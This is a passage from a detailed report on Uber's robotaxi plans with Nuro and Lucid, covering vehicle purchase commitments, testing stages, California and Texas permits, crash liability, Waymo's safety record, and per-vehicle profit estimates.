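| July 2025 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| April 2026 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 |

Uber raised its total by 15,000 vehicles but reduced its commitment to the Gravity, the only Lucid robotaxi that exists, though it can still buy more of them. The midsize car should be considerably cheaper, with a planned starting price below $50,000 before the self-driving equipment, according to Lucid (2026).

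Uber's promise to buy 35,000 cars is conditional. Both minimums depend on Lucid continuing to produce the ordinary version of each model, meeting quality thresholds and delivering on time. Lucid may stop making the Gravity at any time if it gives notice. If it then cannot extend production of the robotaxi long enough to complete Uber's order, Uber no longer has to buy the remaining cars. Purchases of the midsize car outside the United States also depend on Lucid obtaining and keeping the necessary approvals.

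Lucid planned to start producing the Gravity robotaxi in late 2026. The standard Gravity is already on sale, and more than 100 modified ones are in road tests, as Kothari reports. But in late November, AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) still listed fleet production as a future step, to follow employee rides and precede the public launch. Lucid could easily miss its target by a few months.

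The midsize robotaxi is much further away. Lucid aims to start production in late 2028, and the six-year purchase period begins only then, so Uber has until about late 2034 to complete that order. This car accounts for more than 70 percent of the minimum fleet. Lucid has named its first two midsize models, the Cosmos and the Earth, but has not announced whether the robotaxi will be based on either. Nuro will have to repeat much of its work on sensors, braking response and calibration for the new car, although its controls may well be similar to those of the first Lucid.

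Uber or its fleet partners will own and operate the vehicles, and Nuro buys none of them. The owners therefore have to find rides for them and bear the loss if the cars stand idle.

### What Uber has given up and what it has kept

The clearest way to see the change since 2018 is to compare who does each task:

| Task | ATG's test cars in 2018 | Planned Lucid robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Riders, fares and dispatch | Uber | Uber |
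| Driving software | ATG | Nuro |
| Choice of sensors and computer | ATG | Nuro |
| Base vehicle | Volvo | Lucid |
| Installing the self-driving hardware | ATG | Lucid |
| Road tests with safety drivers | ATG | Nuro |
| Ownership of the cars | Uber | Uber or its fleet partners |
| Help when the software is unsure | Safety driver in the car | Remote assistance, probably from Uber |

Uber no longer does the engineering or the testing. If the software repeatedly misjudged pedestrians, Uber could not correct it itself, as ATG did after the Tempe crash. It would have to ask Nuro for a fix, and its own engineers might not be able to tell whether that fix was adequate.

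Uber has kept the customers and most of the daily operation. It decides which trips the cars get, what riders pay and what they see on the screens, and it specified some of the changes to the Gravity. Because Uber dispatches the cars, it can stop sending them passengers as soon as it doubts their safety, without waiting for Nuro or Lucid to agree. Halting trips is a crude measure, but it is the decision ATG most needed someone to make in March 2018, when Robbie Miller warned Uber about its test program.

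Splitting the work among three companies could make such a warning more effective. Lucid and Uber would both suffer if Nuro tested carelessly, and neither has staff whose careers depend on Nuro's test results. At ATG, the same organization set the mileage goals, supervised the drivers and judged the risks. But a second company offers protection only if it has the information it needs and is willing to object, and Volvo's part in ATG's program did not prevent the Tempe crash.

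## Testing, permits and responsibility for safety

Nuro had a converted Lucid driving itself on a closed track by July 2025, and 16 months later it began running the car on public roads without a safety driver. California still has to approve the last step, charging the public for rides in a car with no driver.

### From a Las Vegas track to public roads

| Stage | Start | Protection if the software makes a mistake |
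|---|---|---|
| Closed-course tests in Las Vegas | By July 2025 | No public traffic |
| Public roads, driven by hand | Autumn 2025 | A human does the driving |
| Public roads, self-driving | December 2025 | Safety driver |
| Rides for Uber employees | April 2026 | Safety driver |
| Driverless testing | Announced November 24, 2026 | The car's own backup systems and remote staff |

Nuro also tests its software in simulation, where engineers can repeat a traffic scene with many small changes, such as a pedestrian setting off half a second later. But simulated pedestrians do only what engineers program them to do, and simulated brakes may respond differently from real ones. On a closed course, Nuro can test the real car without endangering the public. Nuro (2025) describes a Las Vegas course, opened in 2021, that its staff can rearrange to match situations its cars have met on the road.

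Lucid delivered the first test cars in September 2025. People were still driving them manually at the end of October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Self-driving tests began in the Bay Area in December (Lucid, 2026) and later spread to Houston. Uber employees took their first rides on April 13, 2026, according to Electrek (2026). Those rides tested how the app, the pickups and the car worked together. By May, Nuro had nearly 100 test cars.

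Faisal reports that Nuro ran driverless tests in Las Vegas before removing the safety driver on public roads. The tests included encounters with pedestrians and road users who ignored the right of way. ATG's software failed in this kind of situation in Tempe, so these are the right tests to run, but Nuro has not said how often the car passed them.

Nuro began driverless testing on roads it knew well. By March 2025, one of its delivery robots already had permission to drive at up to 45 mph with nobody on board in Palo Alto, Mountain View and Los Altos, according to a permit list from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2025). An older, slower robot could also drive in Sunnyvale, the fourth city in the November tests.

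### Figures missing from the November announcement

Kothari, GeekRadar and Faisal covered the November 24 announcement, but none reports how many miles the cars had driven without a safety driver, how often remote staff had helped them, or how often safety drivers had taken over during the previous year. Kothari writes that the driverless tests include more than 100 Gravitys. That is about the size of the whole test fleet, so it may be the number of cars equipped for the tests, with far fewer driving without a safety driver at any one time.

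The number of takeovers would be especially useful. A car that needs help every 100 miles is not ready to drive without a safety driver, but one that needs help every 50,000 miles might be. The figure would still need context, because a developer can lower it by testing on easy roads.

California publishes takeover figures every year. The latest, in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), cover December 2024 to November 2025, ending just before Nuro began testing the self-driving Gravity. If the state keeps the same schedule, figures for the Gravity's first year of testing will appear around February 2027, shortly before or after the public launch. They would include at most about a week of driverless testing.

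None of the three accounts explains why the public launch was delayed from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Samarth Kejriwal, said the first driverless passenger rides would come "in the coming months", so even the employee rides may slip into 2027.

### California's two regulators

The DMV decides whether a self-driving car may use California's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates ride-hailing companies such as Uber, decides whether the car may carry passengers and charge them. Nuro needs both to approve a paid driverless service:

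| Permit | Regulator | What it allows | Nuro's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Self-driving tests on any public road in the state | Held |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests without a safety driver, within set limits | Received in April 2026 |
| Drivered pilot | CPUC | Free passenger rides with a safety driver | Announced on May 8, 2026 |
| Deployment | DMV | Use by the public outside a testing program | Not applied for as of May 2026 |
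| Driverless ride-hailing | CPUC | Paid rides without a safety driver | Not applied for as of May 2026 |

The last two entries come from Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*. The CPUC also offers a driverless pilot permit, which allows free rides for the public without a safety driver.

Nuro received its driverless testing permit in April, according to its own May 8 statement and an InsideEVs story updated with information from the DMV. Faisal dates the permit to May, when the news appeared. Nuro waited about seven months after receiving the permit before it announced any driverless tests.

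The permit covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, by day or night, in light rain and fog, at up to 45 mph. It does not cover the city of San Francisco, where Uber employees have ridden with a safety driver. By March 2025, Waymo's permits allowed it to drive in San Francisco at any speed and in any weather.

These limits reduce the number of situations the car has to handle, but they would not have prevented the Tempe crash. ATG's car hit Herzberg at night, on a dry city street, at less than 45 mph, and Nuro's permit allows driverless testing in all of those conditions.

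### Can the service open by the end of March?

California tightened its rules in April 2026, the month Nuro received the permit. The developer of a car must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state is phasing in some of the rules.

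If Nuro is subject to the full requirement, it could not have applied for deployment before it began driverless testing. The total of 50,000 miles is manageable. A hundred cars would need to drive 500 miles each, while ten cars driving 100 miles a day would finish in 50 days, or by the middle of January if they started on November 24.

Nuro might qualify for a shorter route. In March 2025 it held a permit to deploy its delivery robots in the same two counties at up to 35 mph. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires only 25,000 test miles, with or without a safety driver, from a company that amends an existing permit. Nuro's test fleet probably passed that total long ago. But the robots' permit would need to be still valid, and the DMV would have to accept a switch from a small robot to a passenger SUV as an amendment.

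The regulators' reviews are harder to predict than the mileage. Waymo asked the CPUC in December 2022 for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, and the commission approved it in August 2023, over the city's objections. A later request to expand the service took about six weeks in early 2024. Nuro could open by the end of March if both reviews go quickly, but one long review would delay it. The companies could also announce a launch without offering the service they have promised, by starting with free rides or keeping safety drivers in the cars.

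### Houston and the Texas rules

Uber, Nuro and Lucid plan to open in Houston, their second city, in mid-2027, according to their *Uber, Nuro, and Lucid to Bring Robotaxi Service to Houston in 2027*. Nuro has worked in Houston since 2019 and is testing the Gravity there with safety drivers. Uber has secured a 50,000-square-foot depot and a separate charging site, so it is spending money on Houston before the Bay Area service has carried a paying rider.

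Texas used to let companies run driverless cars without state permission. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires a company to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or goods commercially with nobody at the wheel. The requirement took effect in May 2026. The company must certify that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and come to a safe stop if the system fails. The department can suspend or restrict the authorization if the cars endanger the public.

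Texas relies mainly on the company's own certification, while California also requires a minimum mileage and a detailed safety argument. Nuro may therefore find it easier to get permission in Houston, but Texas officials will know less about the car when they decide. The companies praised the state's "clear regulatory framework" in their Houston announcement but did not say whether Nuro had applied for permission.

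Texas also requires a plan for police and firefighters. Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (April 2026) limits the driverless Gravity to surface streets with speed limits of 45 mph or less. With a safety driver, the car may use highways at up to 70 mph. Houston is spread out and depends on its freeways, so a robotaxi restricted to surface streets would be slow on many longer trips.

The plan also excludes driving in heavy rain, heavy fog, snow and ice. A car caught in these conditions stops and waits until the weather improves or a remote operator takes control. Houston has frequent downpours, and a storm could stop much of the fleet just when more people want a ride.

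### Who must now prevent ATG's failures?

The NTSB found faults in ATG's software, its supervision of safety drivers, its management and Arizona's oversight. Several organizations now share responsibility for preventing similar faults:

| Failure in 2018 | Who must prevent it now | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software did not predict a pedestrian's path | Nuro | Nuro describes the kinds of test it ran but gives no results |
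| Delayed braking; Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Nuro and Lucid | Lucid explains how its brakes follow Nuro's requests, but not how its own emergency braking fits in |
| Safety driver not watching the road | Nuro | The companies' test announcements do not explain how Nuro monitors its drivers |
| No formal system for managing safety risks | Nuro, with Uber as its largest customer | Nuro is preparing a safety case but has not published it |
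| No state review of the test program | California and Texas | Both states now require permission and publish their rules |

The evidence about the states is the strongest because their rules are public. Most of the evidence about the companies comes from their own announcements, which describe what the companies do but rarely how well it works.

Nuro still has to keep its safety drivers attentive in Houston and on any Bay Area test where it uses them. It is hard to stay alert while supervising a machine that rarely fails, and hardest in the middle of the night, when some drivers must work because the cars run 24 hours a day. Nuro may well use cameras and short shifts to keep drivers alert, but it has not described such measures in its announcements.

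Driverless testing moves part of the problem to remote staff. Under Nuro's plan for Texas, a remote assistant monitors each Gravity that drives without a human on board, but the plan does not specify how many cars one person watches. Remote workers can lose concentration, as safety drivers do, and cannot step in quickly enough in an emergency. Nuro says the car can keep driving safely after any single fault. After a serious fault, it turns on its hazard lights and stops.

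### Nuro's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a broad claim, for example that the Gravity can drive safely in Santa Clara County without a human. The developer divides this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Evidence that the car avoids people who cross a 45 mph road at night might come from thousands of simulations, track tests with dummies and records of real encounters.

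Under the July 2025 plan, Nuro leads this work across "dozens of categories", as RTTNews reported. California requires a description of the safety case with each application for deployment, and it must cover five subjects:

- Functional safety is protection against faults, such as a broken sensor or a computer that shuts down.
- Safety of the intended function is protection against harm when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate.
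- Artificial intelligence safety deals with the risks of software that learns from examples.
- Cybersecurity is protection against attackers who might interfere with the car.
- Operational safety includes the people and procedures around the car, such as remote assistance and maintenance.

The second subject is the most relevant to the Tempe crash. No sensor or brake failed there, and ATG's software worked as designed, so a review that looked only for broken parts would have missed the flaws in the design.

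ATG had no formal safety plan, so a thorough safety case would be a real improvement. The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and chooses the evidence, and may overlook a hazard that later kills someone. The DMV can bring in outside experts to review the description, but the rules do not require it to. Uber has good reason to ask for the whole safety case, because it will be putting its customers in the cars.

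### Crash reports and traffic violations

Since 2021, a federal order from NHTSA has required companies, including Nuro, to report certain crashes that happen while a self-driving system is on or within 30 seconds after it switches off. They have only days to report the most serious ones. A company applying to deploy self-driving vehicles in California must also give the DMV copies of its federal crash reports from the previous year.

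Crash reports omit near misses. ATG's safety drivers often encountered jaywalkers before March 2018, but a crash database would not have shown how badly the software handled them. California now also requires data on hard braking, system failures and cars that become stuck.

A developer can improve its hard-braking figures by making its car slower to brake, much as ATG did with its one-second delay. The DMV would have to compare the figures with collisions and miles driven to tell a car that drives smoothly from one that reacts too late.

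Police in California can now issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Local officials can order the cars out of an emergency area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, area or speed without withdrawing its permit, whereas Arizona could only suspend Uber's tests or let them continue.

### Who would be liable for a crash

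Uber was the one obvious company for Herzberg's family to pursue after the Tempe crash. If the new robotaxi crashed, an injured person might sue Nuro over the software, Lucid over the vehicle, and Uber or a fleet company as the vehicle's owner. Lucid's contract with Uber frees Lucid from liability for Nuro's updates, but a contract between two companies does not normally prevent an outsider from suing either of them.

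California requires Nuro, as the permit holder, to show that it can pay damages through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The owner of the car needs separate insurance. These rules do not determine how the companies would split a large damages award, and the public documents do not show whether Nuro has promised to cover Uber's losses.

Vasquez, the safety driver, was the only person charged after the Tempe crash. If a driverless car killed someone, prosecutors would have to charge a company, a manager or a remote worker instead, and it would probably be harder to prove that one person's negligence caused the death.

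The Tempe investigators had to rely on ATG's logs to learn what its software had perceived. California's deployment rules define a separate recorder that stores data on the self-driving sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. A record that all sides accept will matter even more with three companies that may blame one another. But sensor data would not necessarily show why Nuro's neural network selected a particular path.

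### How Uber checks its partners

Uber has said little publicly about how it decides whether a partner's car is safe enough for its customers. In their announcements in January 2026 and of the Houston plan, the companies assign testing and validation to Nuro and mention no separate approval by Uber. Kejriwal said in November that Uber would work with its partners on operations, infrastructure and the in-car experience. Uber may review Nuro's evidence privately, and its $500 million commitment gives it the standing to insist on a review. Outsiders can't tell how strict any such review is.

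Incidents with Waymo show why the review matters. In 2025 Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, the two cities where customers book them through Uber. NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a video of an incident in Atlanta. By late November Austin's school district had counted 19 violations, some of them after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December.

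Uber kept offering Waymo rides in both cities. It may have judged that the cars were still safer overall than human drivers, which is defensible. But Uber could not repair the fault itself, and suspending the cars would have hurt its relations with the largest robotaxi company in the country. It could face a similar choice with Nuro after investing far more money.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo offers the best available evidence of how safe a driverless service can be. It has about 4,000 vehicles in more than a dozen metropolitan areas, according to Maxwell. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

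Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it chose for comparison. But the difference covers a great many miles and is large enough that a modest error in the human benchmark would not eliminate it.

Injury figures leave out some dangerous driving. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so these events would not have worsened its injury-crash rate. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but continued to operate on city streets. At the end of November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

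Nuro's driverless cars are not yet allowed on freeways, so the ban does not directly affect its first tests. But surface streets also have construction zones and police officers directing traffic. Waymo's software still handled some situations badly after years of service and hundreds of millions of miles, and Nuro should expect more such situations.

### Why Waymo's figures do not apply to Nuro

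Waymo's record shows that a driverless car can be safer than a human driver, but it applies only to Waymo's own software, sensors, vehicles and staff, in the places where it drives. It doesn't show that Nuro's car is safer than a human driver, since Nuro uses none of Waymo's driving software and has only just started driverless testing in the Gravity. Two systems can qualify as Level 4 and still differ greatly in how often they crash, because the level describes who does the driving, not how well.

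Nuro's own testing will not provide a comparable figure before launch. Suppose that human drivers in its area have four injury crashes per million miles, or one every 250,000 miles. In 50,000 driverless miles, a car exactly as safe as those drivers would have an average of 0.2 injury crashes. The chance that it would have none is:

e^(−0.2) = 82 percent

A car twice as dangerous as a human driver would still have a 67 percent chance of completing California's required 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A clean record is thus weak evidence that a system is good, although the requirement can reveal a very bad one. The safety case and the data on smaller failures therefore matter a great deal before launch.

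Under the same assumption, Nuro would need to drive about 750,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its car was safer than a human driver. A hundred robotaxis driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 75 days, so useful injury figures could be available within months of a public launch if Nuro publishes them. Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads. The same calculation for deaths requires 250 million miles, which that fleet would take 68 years to drive.

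## How the partner model is meant to pay

Uber's profit on a self-driving trip depends on who pays for the car, its upkeep and its software. Uber's contracts with developers and fleet owners can divide those costs in several ways.

### Who gets the driver's share

In the simplest contract, the developer or a fleet company owns the car, and Uber sells the ride and keeps a percentage of the fare as commission. Uber had not disclosed that percentage for self-driving trips when the Financial Times' *Uber commits $10bn to robotaxis in strategy shift* appeared in April 2026. For rides with human drivers, the newspaper put Uber's share at about 30 percent at the end of 2025. Uber replied that this figure included insurance, and that it kept less than 20 percent in the United States after insurance and incentives.

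Suppose a rider pays $15, after taxes and tolls, and Uber keeps 20 percent, or $3. The other $12, which would have gone to a driver, goes to the car's owner, who has to pay for the car, its upkeep and its software. If the car sits idle, Uber earns nothing from it but doesn't have to pay for it either.

Uber can also buy driving capacity by paying the owner a fixed rate, for example $325, for every day the car is available. Uber then keeps all the fares. The owner still gets what would have been the driver's share, but Uber now gains from a busy day and loses money on a slow one.

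If Uber owns the car, it collects the whole fare and pays every cost. The money that would have gone to a driver goes to the carmaker, the software developer, lenders, insurers, depot workers and remote staff, and Uber keeps anything left over. Uber can also lend to a fleet company or guarantee its debts, which gives it less to gain than owning the cars, but it can still lose money if the fleet fails. The Lucid robotaxis will involve ownership or financing of this kind.

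Riders will probably get some of the driver's share too, because competing fleets can use their lower costs to reduce fares.

### What the $10 billion is for

In August 2026 Uber told investors that it expected to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving cars "over the coming years" through equity investments, infrastructure and commitments to buy vehicles (*Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks*, 2026). That is about five times what Uber spent on ATG and its other technology programs between 2016 and 2020.

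On Uber's call with analysts that day, Krishnamurthy, the chief financial officer, divided the plan into two parts. Uber buys shares in the companies that write the driving software, and it uses its balance sheet to get services started. The second part includes support for fleet operations, real estate such as depots, and commitments to carmakers.

Carmakers want such commitments because they have to pay for tooling and parts long before they sell a robotaxi. The strictest form is take-or-pay, where the buyer must take an agreed number of vehicles or pay for them anyway. Uber uses the broader term "vehicle offtake commitments", which leaves unclear how binding they are. Weak demand for rides is not among the published exceptions to its Lucid order.

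Krishnamurthy said Uber had already announced most of the $10 billion in investments over the year or so before August. In April the Financial Times calculated a similar total using analysts' estimates and information from people familiar with the deals, with more than $2.5 billion for equity stakes and more than $7.5 billion for robotaxi fleets. It reported that the agreements depended on partners reaching deployment milestones. If partners are late, Uber may spend less than $10 billion, but it will also have fewer cars.

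Uber also committed $50 million in November to expand self-driving services in Dubai by 2027, according to The National's *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027* (2026). If each of the 15 cities Uber hoped to serve by the end of 2026 needed that much, the total would be $750 million.

Uber has also returned to collecting driving data. A team called AV Labs is putting hundreds of cars with sensors on the road to record the situations that ride-hailing cars encounter. Khosrowshahi said Uber could share the same data with all its partners, so they would not each have to search for the same rare events. Uber says the team is not trying to build a self-driving system again.

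### Stakes in developers and carmakers

Uber's largest known equity commitment is to Rivian, which is developing both the car and its driving software:

| Company | Uber's commitment | Conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivian | Up to $1.25 billion | The sum is a maximum; Uber's deals generally depend on milestones | Partnership in place by April 2026; first cars expected in 2028 |
| Nuro | Nearly $500 million | Part depends on milestones | Partnership began in July 2025; Reuters reported the total in June 2026 |
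| Lucid | $500 million | Uber's separate order for cars depends on production, quality and delivery | Reached this total in April 2026 |
| Wayve | Uber's August statements give no sum | Uber's software investments usually have milestones | Uber was an investor by April 2026 |
| Waabi | Uber's August statements give no sum | Waabi aims to put 25,000 robotaxis exclusively on Uber | Announced its robotaxi plan in January 2026 |

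The first three commitments add up to about $2.25 billion. If the Financial Times counted them the same way, its total leaves at least $250 million for Wayve, the Canadian self-driving truck developer Waabi and others. Nvidia has invested in Wayve and Waabi alongside Uber.

Lucid makes cars, so it fits poorly with Krishnamurthy's description of buying shares in software developers. Uber's $500 million helps keep Lucid in business long enough to deliver the vehicles. In August, after an analyst asked whether Lucid could meet its commitments, Khosrowshahi defended the company. He pointed to cost cuts under its new chief executive and to the backing of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which is also a large investor in Uber.

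### Did Uber's money attract other investors?

On the August call, Krishnamurthy said that by acting as an anchor, a large early backer whose commitment encourages others, Uber had helped its partners raise another $2.50 for every dollar it invested.

Some of that money would probably have come anyway, because a successful road test can attract both Uber and a venture fund. If half of the $2.50 would have come without Uber, each Uber dollar brought in only $1.25. To estimate Uber's effect, analysts would need to compare its partners with similar developers it did not back, or ask the other investors what they would have done without Uber.

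### The cost of 35,000 cars, and how many trips they could carry

On the same call, Khosrowshahi said the Lucid car could cost between $70,000 and $80,000. At those prices, Uber's minimum order would cost:

35,000 × $70,000 = $2.45 billion

35,000 × $80,000 = $2.8 billion

This is roughly a quarter of the $10 billion. The bill could be lower, because at least 25,000 of the cars will be the cheaper midsize model. It could also be higher, because Khosrowshahi did not say whether his range includes Nuro's sensors and computer.

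Uber also says its partners have committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network. The Lucid order and Waabi's plan account for half of them. At Lucid's prices, all 120,000 would cost between $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion, nearly all of Uber's planned spending, so other owners will have to pay for many of them. But Krishnamurthy gave these vehicles as an example of where Uber would use its balance sheet, so Uber may carry some of the risk even on cars it does not own.

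How much they carry depends on utilization, the amount of paid work a vehicle does. Khosrowshahi said robotaxis on Uber often make between the mid-20s and low 30s in trips per vehicle per day, and that Uber as a whole handles about 300 million trips a week. The table uses 25 and 32 trips a day:

| Fleet | Trips per week | Share of Uber's current trips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 cars | 350,000 to 448,000 | 0.1 percent |
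| 35,000 cars | 6.1 million to 7.8 million | 2.0 to 2.6 percent |
| 120,000 cars | 21.0 million to 26.9 million | 7.0 to 9.0 percent |

Uber counts food deliveries as trips, so robotaxis would make up a larger share of its rides than of its trips. The first row is close to Uber's plan for 2027. Uber expects to have about 700 driverless cars on its platform by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Two thousand is less than 2 percent of the 120,000.

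Demand for Uber's existing services is growing faster than robotaxis can meet it. Uber handled 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter of 2026, 16 percent more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). That is about 43 million extra trips a week, considerably more than all 120,000 vehicles would carry. Uber will therefore need more human drivers and couriers for several years, even if its partners deliver every car on time.

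### What one robotaxi might earn

Uber has not published fares or running costs for the Lucid robotaxi. In the following estimate, the price and number of trips come from Khosrowshahi's ranges. Everything else is an assumption, including that Uber owns the car and that the car works every day.

| Item | Basis | Dollars per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | 27 trips (Uber's range) at $15 after taxes and tolls (assumed) | 405 |
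| Nuro's license fee | 20 percent of fares (assumed) | −81 |
| Electricity, tires and repairs | $2 a trip (assumed) | −54 |
| Payment processing and customer support | $1.50 a trip (assumed) | −41 |
| Depot, charging and cleaning staff | Fixed cost (assumed) | −60 |
| Insurance | Fixed cost (assumed) | −40 |
| Remote assistance | Fixed cost (assumed) | −40 |
| Purchase of the car | $75,000 (Uber's range) over five years with no resale value (assumed) | −41 |
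| Interest | 8 percent a year on half the price, the average amount owed (assumed) | −8 |
| **Profit** | | **40** |

At $40 a day, one car would earn nearly $15,000 a year and 35,000 cars would earn about $510 million. The profit is only a tenth of the fares, however, so a modest error in one assumption could eliminate it. Making each of the main assumptions 20 percent worse gives these results:

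| Change | Profit or loss per day |
|---|---|
| Car costs $90,000 instead of $75,000 | $30 profit |
| License fee is 24 percent of fares instead of 20 | $24 profit |
| Depot, insurance and remote assistance cost $168 instead of $140 | $12 profit |
| Car makes 21.6 trips instead of 27 | $6 loss |
| Average fare is $12 instead of $15 | $25 loss |

Profit depends most on the fare. At 27 trips a day, the car loses money if the average fare drops below about $13.10. The number of trips is the second most important factor. At the $15 fare, the car needs about 22 trips a day to break even. The price of the car matters much less because a busy robotaxi spreads it over almost 50,000 trips in five years.

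Fares already vary by more than that margin. Uber estimated in its *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that self-driving rides cost about 20 percent less in Los Angeles, and at least 15 percent more in San Francisco, than an equivalent trip on UberX, its standard service. Riders may pay extra for novelty at first, but Uber expects the novelty to fade.

Khosrowshahi expects robotaxis to start with low margins, as Uber's other new products have, and those margins to improve as the business grows. On Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), he said the deals Uber was signing would be profitable at scale at current fares. But fares may fall once several companies have driverless cars. Kalanick made this argument when he called self-driving cars existential for Uber, and it applies as much to a fleet Uber owns as to one that competes with it.

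The same assumptions show how the type of contract changes Uber's risk. This table compares Uber's daily income under a 20 percent commission, a capacity contract at $325 a day and ownership. Uber pays for payment processing and support in every case, and under the first two contracts the car's owner pays the other costs:

| Trips per day | Commission | Buying capacity | Owning the car |
|---|---|---|---|
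| 14 | $21 | −$136 | −$70 |
| 27 | $41 | $40 | $40 |
| 32 | $48 | $107 | $83 |

With these figures, Uber earns about the same from each contract at 27 trips. On a commission, it still makes money when the car is half as busy. As an owner, it earns more from a very busy car but has to invest $75,000 first. Uber's earnings vary most when it buys capacity, because it pays the full rate even when a car is idle and incurs little electricity cost and almost no fees to Nuro. But Uber could let a short capacity contract expire, while selling thousands of used robotaxis might take years.

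### The case for busier cars

Uber's main argument for the partner model is that its network keeps robotaxis busier than a developer could on its own. Demand for rides varies by day and hour. Uber says that in Austin, demand on a typical Monday is about 45 percent of Saturday's, and demand at the quietest times of day is about 5 percent of the weekly peak.

Suppose a city needs 1,000 cars at its busiest moment. A company with only robotaxis can buy all 1,000 and leave 950 of them idle at the quietest time, or buy fewer and turn riders away at the peak. On Uber, 300 robotaxis could all work whenever demand exceeded 30 percent of the peak, and human drivers could take the other trips. The drivers, rather than Uber, pay for their cars when they stay at home, which is a large part of why the mixed network looks efficient.

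Uber estimates that robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta make about 30 percent more trips per day than those in other major self-driving markets, and more than twice as many as those in Los Angeles. This is the best evidence for the model, but it relies on Uber's estimates of other companies' fleets. Trips per day is also an imperfect measure, because a car in Los Angeles could make fewer but longer trips and still earn as much per hour.

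The early results may also be hard to repeat with a larger fleet. Uber had hundreds of robotaxis in the two cities and could send them to the trips that suited them best. Additional cars would have to serve the remaining trips, which suit them less well. Uber says utilization stayed stable as it added cars and expanded the service areas, but hundreds of cars are a small test of a plan involving tens of thousands. Waymo plans to leave Uber's app in both cities, so Uber will also have to show that it can achieve similar results with other partners' cars.

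A mixed network also needs enough human drivers to stay. If robotaxis take the steady daytime work, drivers could be left with only short periods of peak demand and might quit. Uber says this has not happened in Austin or Atlanta, where both the number of drivers and their average hourly earnings rose during 2025.

### Is Uber's cut worth paying?

Neel Mehta, a partner at the investment firm G2, agreed in the Financial Times that Uber could increase utilization, but questioned whether the economics would still be attractive "after Uber takes its cut".

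Suppose a developer's own app gives each car 20 trips a day at $15, for $300 in fares. With Uber's 30 percent improvement, the car makes 26 trips. After a 20 percent commission the developer receives $12 for each one:

26 × $12 = $312

The six extra trips also add about $12 in electricity, tires and repairs, which uses up the whole gain. The developer comes out ahead only because Uber handles payments, customer support and marketing, which the developer would have to pay for if it ran its own app. If Uber took 30 percent, the developer would receive $273 and would probably do better alone. Uber therefore cannot raise its commission much without making the partnership less attractive to developers.

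A developer can also use both apps and send Uber only the cars that would otherwise stand idle. Even $12 a trip is attractive for those cars. Uber expects some developers to do this, which would leave it with many cars on quiet Mondays and few on Saturday nights, when it needs them most.

### Sharing the cost with outside investors

Uber wants fleet companies, institutional investors and private lenders to finance many of the cars. Khosrowshahi has compared this with the way investors finance data centers. A fleet company might borrow most of the price of 1,000 robotaxis and repay the loan from fares. At $75,000 a car, the Lucid order would cost about $2.6 billion. If outsiders paid 80 percent of that, Uber would pay about $525 million.

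Lenders will want to know what the cars are worth if the service fails. Ordinary cars have an established resale market, but a robotaxi is worth little as a robotaxi if Nuro stops updating its software. Lenders may therefore ask Uber to guarantee a minimum income for each car. This would reduce the cash Uber needs at the start, but Uber would still lose money if riders did not come.

### Will robotaxis make Uber a capital-intensive company?

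Uber grew by letting drivers supply the cars. The Financial Times called the robotaxi commitments a striking reversal of that approach, and Walter Piecyk, an analyst at LightShed Partners, called them "step one in a complete narrative change". Nick Jones of the bank BNP Paribas said investors were divided on whether Uber should operate fleets. He asked whether Uber could spend heavily for a while and then pull back, or would permanently need much more capital.

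In *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) prefers partnerships in which Uber does not own the cars. He thinks Uber is increasingly likely to have to finance them because Waymo has been entering new cities on its own. He also warns that driver shortages outside the United States could force Uber to adopt robotaxis faster than it would like and on worse terms.

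Uber can afford the plan. It generated $10.1 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment, in the year to June 2026. Spending $10 billion evenly over five years would use about a fifth of that amount each year. The effect on profit could be more noticeable. Spreading the cost of 35,000 cars at $75,000 each over five years would add $525 million a year in depreciation, about as much as Uber expected to record for the whole company in 2026.

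Adjusted EBITDA excludes depreciation, so it would make an owned fleet look more profitable than it was. A commission business would not get this benefit because it has few cars to depreciate. Krishnamurthy acknowledged in August that robotaxis would affect reported profit and promised to provide figures when large-scale deployment was closer.

### Less money for share buybacks?

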